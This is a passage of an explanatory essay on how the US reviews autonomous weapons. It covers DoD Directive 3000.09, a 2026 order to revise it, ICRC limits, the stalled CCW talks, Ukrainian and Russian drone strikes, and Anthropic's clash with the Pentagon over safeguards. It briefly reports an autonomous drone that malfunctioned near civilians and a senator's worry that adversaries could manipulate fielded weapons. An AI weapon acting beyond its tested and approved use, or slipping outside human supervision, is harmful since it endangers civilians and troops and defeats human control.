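Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. Before they approve a weapon for use, they must verify that operators have adequate training, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

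An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. That fits Wood's view that a weapon is reliable only for a particular use.

Some weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and vessels with people aboard, by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles
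- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The gun in case B falls under the second exemption as long as an operator supervises it, but it must still pass tests and a legal review. The drone in case C would need the senior review. The directive does not cover the underwater vehicle in case A, because the vehicle is unarmed. It doesn't cover mines either.

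These officials approve a weapon for a kind of use. The commander still decides on each release, and must use the weapon consistently with its testing and approval. If a drone was approved for open country, a commander who released it over a town would probably breach the directive, even if the drone hit only enemy trucks.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, though not the separate testing requirements. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). Outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

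### A directive under revision

In June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order a new version of the directive. The Pentagon had 90 days, until about September 3, to produce it, but does not appear to have published it by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. After the update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had no fixed revision cycle before.

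The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for rigorous testing and for systems that are reliable and robust. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. This is a demanding standard, since a reliability figure holds only for the conditions testers covered.

Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident, so that another country would restrict American access to its bases or airspace.

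Other critics want to change what the directive covers. CSIS proposes treating the "kill chain", the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*) would instead update the existing definitions. A wider definition could matter where software proposes targets and a person approves them so quickly that the approval means little. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

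A Senate committee wants to put the review process into law so that the Pentagon could not drop it by rewriting its own policy. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on June 10. The draft would require that human operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. It would also set up a database of failures and near misses.

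The committee also wants the Pentagon to study whether using artificial intelligence erodes essential military skills, which is close to Vallor's worry about moral deskilling. But Liang noted that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the testing office that would have to apply the new standards. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

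The Pentagon is preparing for wider use of autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and officials have since set deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Legal review, and how to speed it up

A new weapon also needs a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it has carried out similar reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026).

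A weapon that passes this review can be used unlawfully, so the commander in case C would still have to decide whether an attack beside the apartment building was proportionate.

Wood and Hamilton explain that the legal review, the senior policy review and the tests all draw on the same evidence, and that learning software makes this evidence go out of date quickly. Even a small change to the training data can alter a drone's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, and testing one version can take longer than building the next. If reviewers wait until the weapon is ready, any defect they find may force engineers to redo every version built on the flawed one.

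One proposal is for armies to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, to give advice when the companies want it. Review would then run alongside development instead of coming at the end. For example, an adviser might tell engineers early on that a drone needs a way to recognise surrender, when adding one is still cheap.

That would probably save time on redesign, but it would not reduce the number of trials required. An army that retrained its drone every week and counted no evidence from earlier versions would have to run about 428 successful trials a day to reach the 2,995 needed to show 99.9% reliability. Simulation might make that possible, if the simulated scenes were realistic enough.

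The advisers may also lack independence. A company that suspects a serious defect can choose not to ask about it, and an adviser who helped to design a weapon may be slow to see its flaws. Wood and Hamilton do not propose to abolish the formal reviews, so armies could reduce this risk by giving the final decision to people who had not advised the company.

### Releases the Red Cross would forbid

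The ICRC would take some of these decisions away from commanders and Pentagon officials. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. Better testing might take a weapon out of the first category but not the second.

For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale. It suggests allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and with a person able to step in and switch the weapon off.

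The two approaches give different answers in the three cases:

| Release | US directive (2023) | ICRC position |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: unarmed underwater vehicle | Not covered | Not covered |
| Case B: ship's gun against missiles | Allowed without senior review if an operator supervises | Could be allowed, within limits |
| Case C: drone sent against soldiers on foot | Possible after senior review | Forbidden |
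| Case C: drone sent against convoys in a town | Possible after senior review, if lawful | Probably ruled out by the limits |

The ICRC's ban on targeting people is much the same as the ban Heyns defends on grounds of dignity, but a state could accept it because of the ICRC's worries about error and the spread of such weapons. Under either ban, an army might have to accept more civilian deaths or give up the mission.

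States have not yet agreed to such a ban. In November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, they gave a group of experts two more years to work on an "instrument" but did not authorize treaty negotiations. JURIST reports that they put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 98 states supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

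*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the text on the last night. At about two in the morning, they were still considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The ICRC said it regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules.

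### Two releases in Ukraine

Armies at war have not waited for new rules. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) summarises two cases that the New Scientist and New York Times reports brought to wider attention.

In the first case, ten Ukrainian drones flew into a field near Bakhmut in about 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that artificial intelligence had identified the targets. He said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The public account seems to rest largely on his word, and he has a commercial interest in describing such weapons as effective.

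Even if he is right, his remark is about how reliably the drones kill, not how well they distinguish soldiers from other people. If the drones kill everything in an area, the commander can protect non-combatants only by choosing an area with none in it. A wounded soldier there, or one trying to surrender, would have had no protection.

The second case is the Russian attack on propane tanks at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The drone looked like a small model aeroplane and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator. It failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians sheltering there.

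| | Near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of the account | A Ukrainian drone maker | Ukrainian officials and experts |
| Reported deaths | At least two soldiers | Three civilians |
| Tested reliability | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who authorised the release | Unknown | Unknown |
| Limit of place | An area selected before launch | A gas station |
| Limit of time | Unknown | Unknown |

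We therefore cannot say whether either weapon had technical qualification. In the Russian case, the drone seems to have malfunctioned in flight, so a good score for recognising propane tanks would have been little help.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when jamming cuts the link to a drone, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. This is a problem for any rule that relies on the weapon's records, as the Senate committee's would, because a drone that explodes on its target may destroy those records. The article also argues that prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose drone kills someone out of sight in a way nobody could foresee, since international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. It proposes enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that make them.

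### A commander who got it wrong

Human judgement can fail too, even when a commander has good information. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former commander of an American Ranger platoon, describes a firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009. The platoon had been fighting for twenty hours and had taken casualties. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers looking through powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire.

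They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one by gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. He thinks a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. But he argues that artificial intelligence "computes; it does not judge", and that close combat on the ground requires judgement. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to work out which.

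His own story only partly supports that conclusion. A human with experience, training and several sources of information judged wrongly, so the story can't show that humans make fewer mistakes than machines. It may instead illustrate Arkin's point that people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Three reports that agree are weaker evidence than they seem if everyone making them expects to see the enemy in the same place. A robot relying on the same reports might have made the same mistake, and we can't tell from one firefight how often humans or robots would make such mistakes.

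The story is better evidence about responsibility. Ramos could say at once what he had been told, why he had believed it and that the order was his. If a released drone had fired on the Rangers, someone would have had to reconstruct the decision from software records.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. He would therefore probably accept case B, but not a robot sent to clear rooms, a mission Arkin once called suitable.

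### When the company that makes the software refuses

A company that sells artificial intelligence to an army may have its own view of which releases are acceptable. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

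Anthropic's stated objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power such weapons, which also needed proper oversight. He did not rule them out permanently, and thought they might prove important for national defence. He objected to mass domestic surveillance, however, on principle, as incompatible with democratic values. He therefore did not share Asaro's or Heyns's position on weapons, and much of his objection to autonomous weapons should lapse if the models become reliable enough and the oversight exists.

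The government's main concern is who decides. Trump's June memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on, and it orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), reads this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

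The government has a good reason not to let a supplier switch off a weapon during a battle, because a commander could hardly call a system reliable if someone outside the chain of command might disable it. But that doesn't justify ignoring a maker's warning about what its product can safely do, just as an army shouldn't drive tanks over a bridge that the engineer says will hold only cars.
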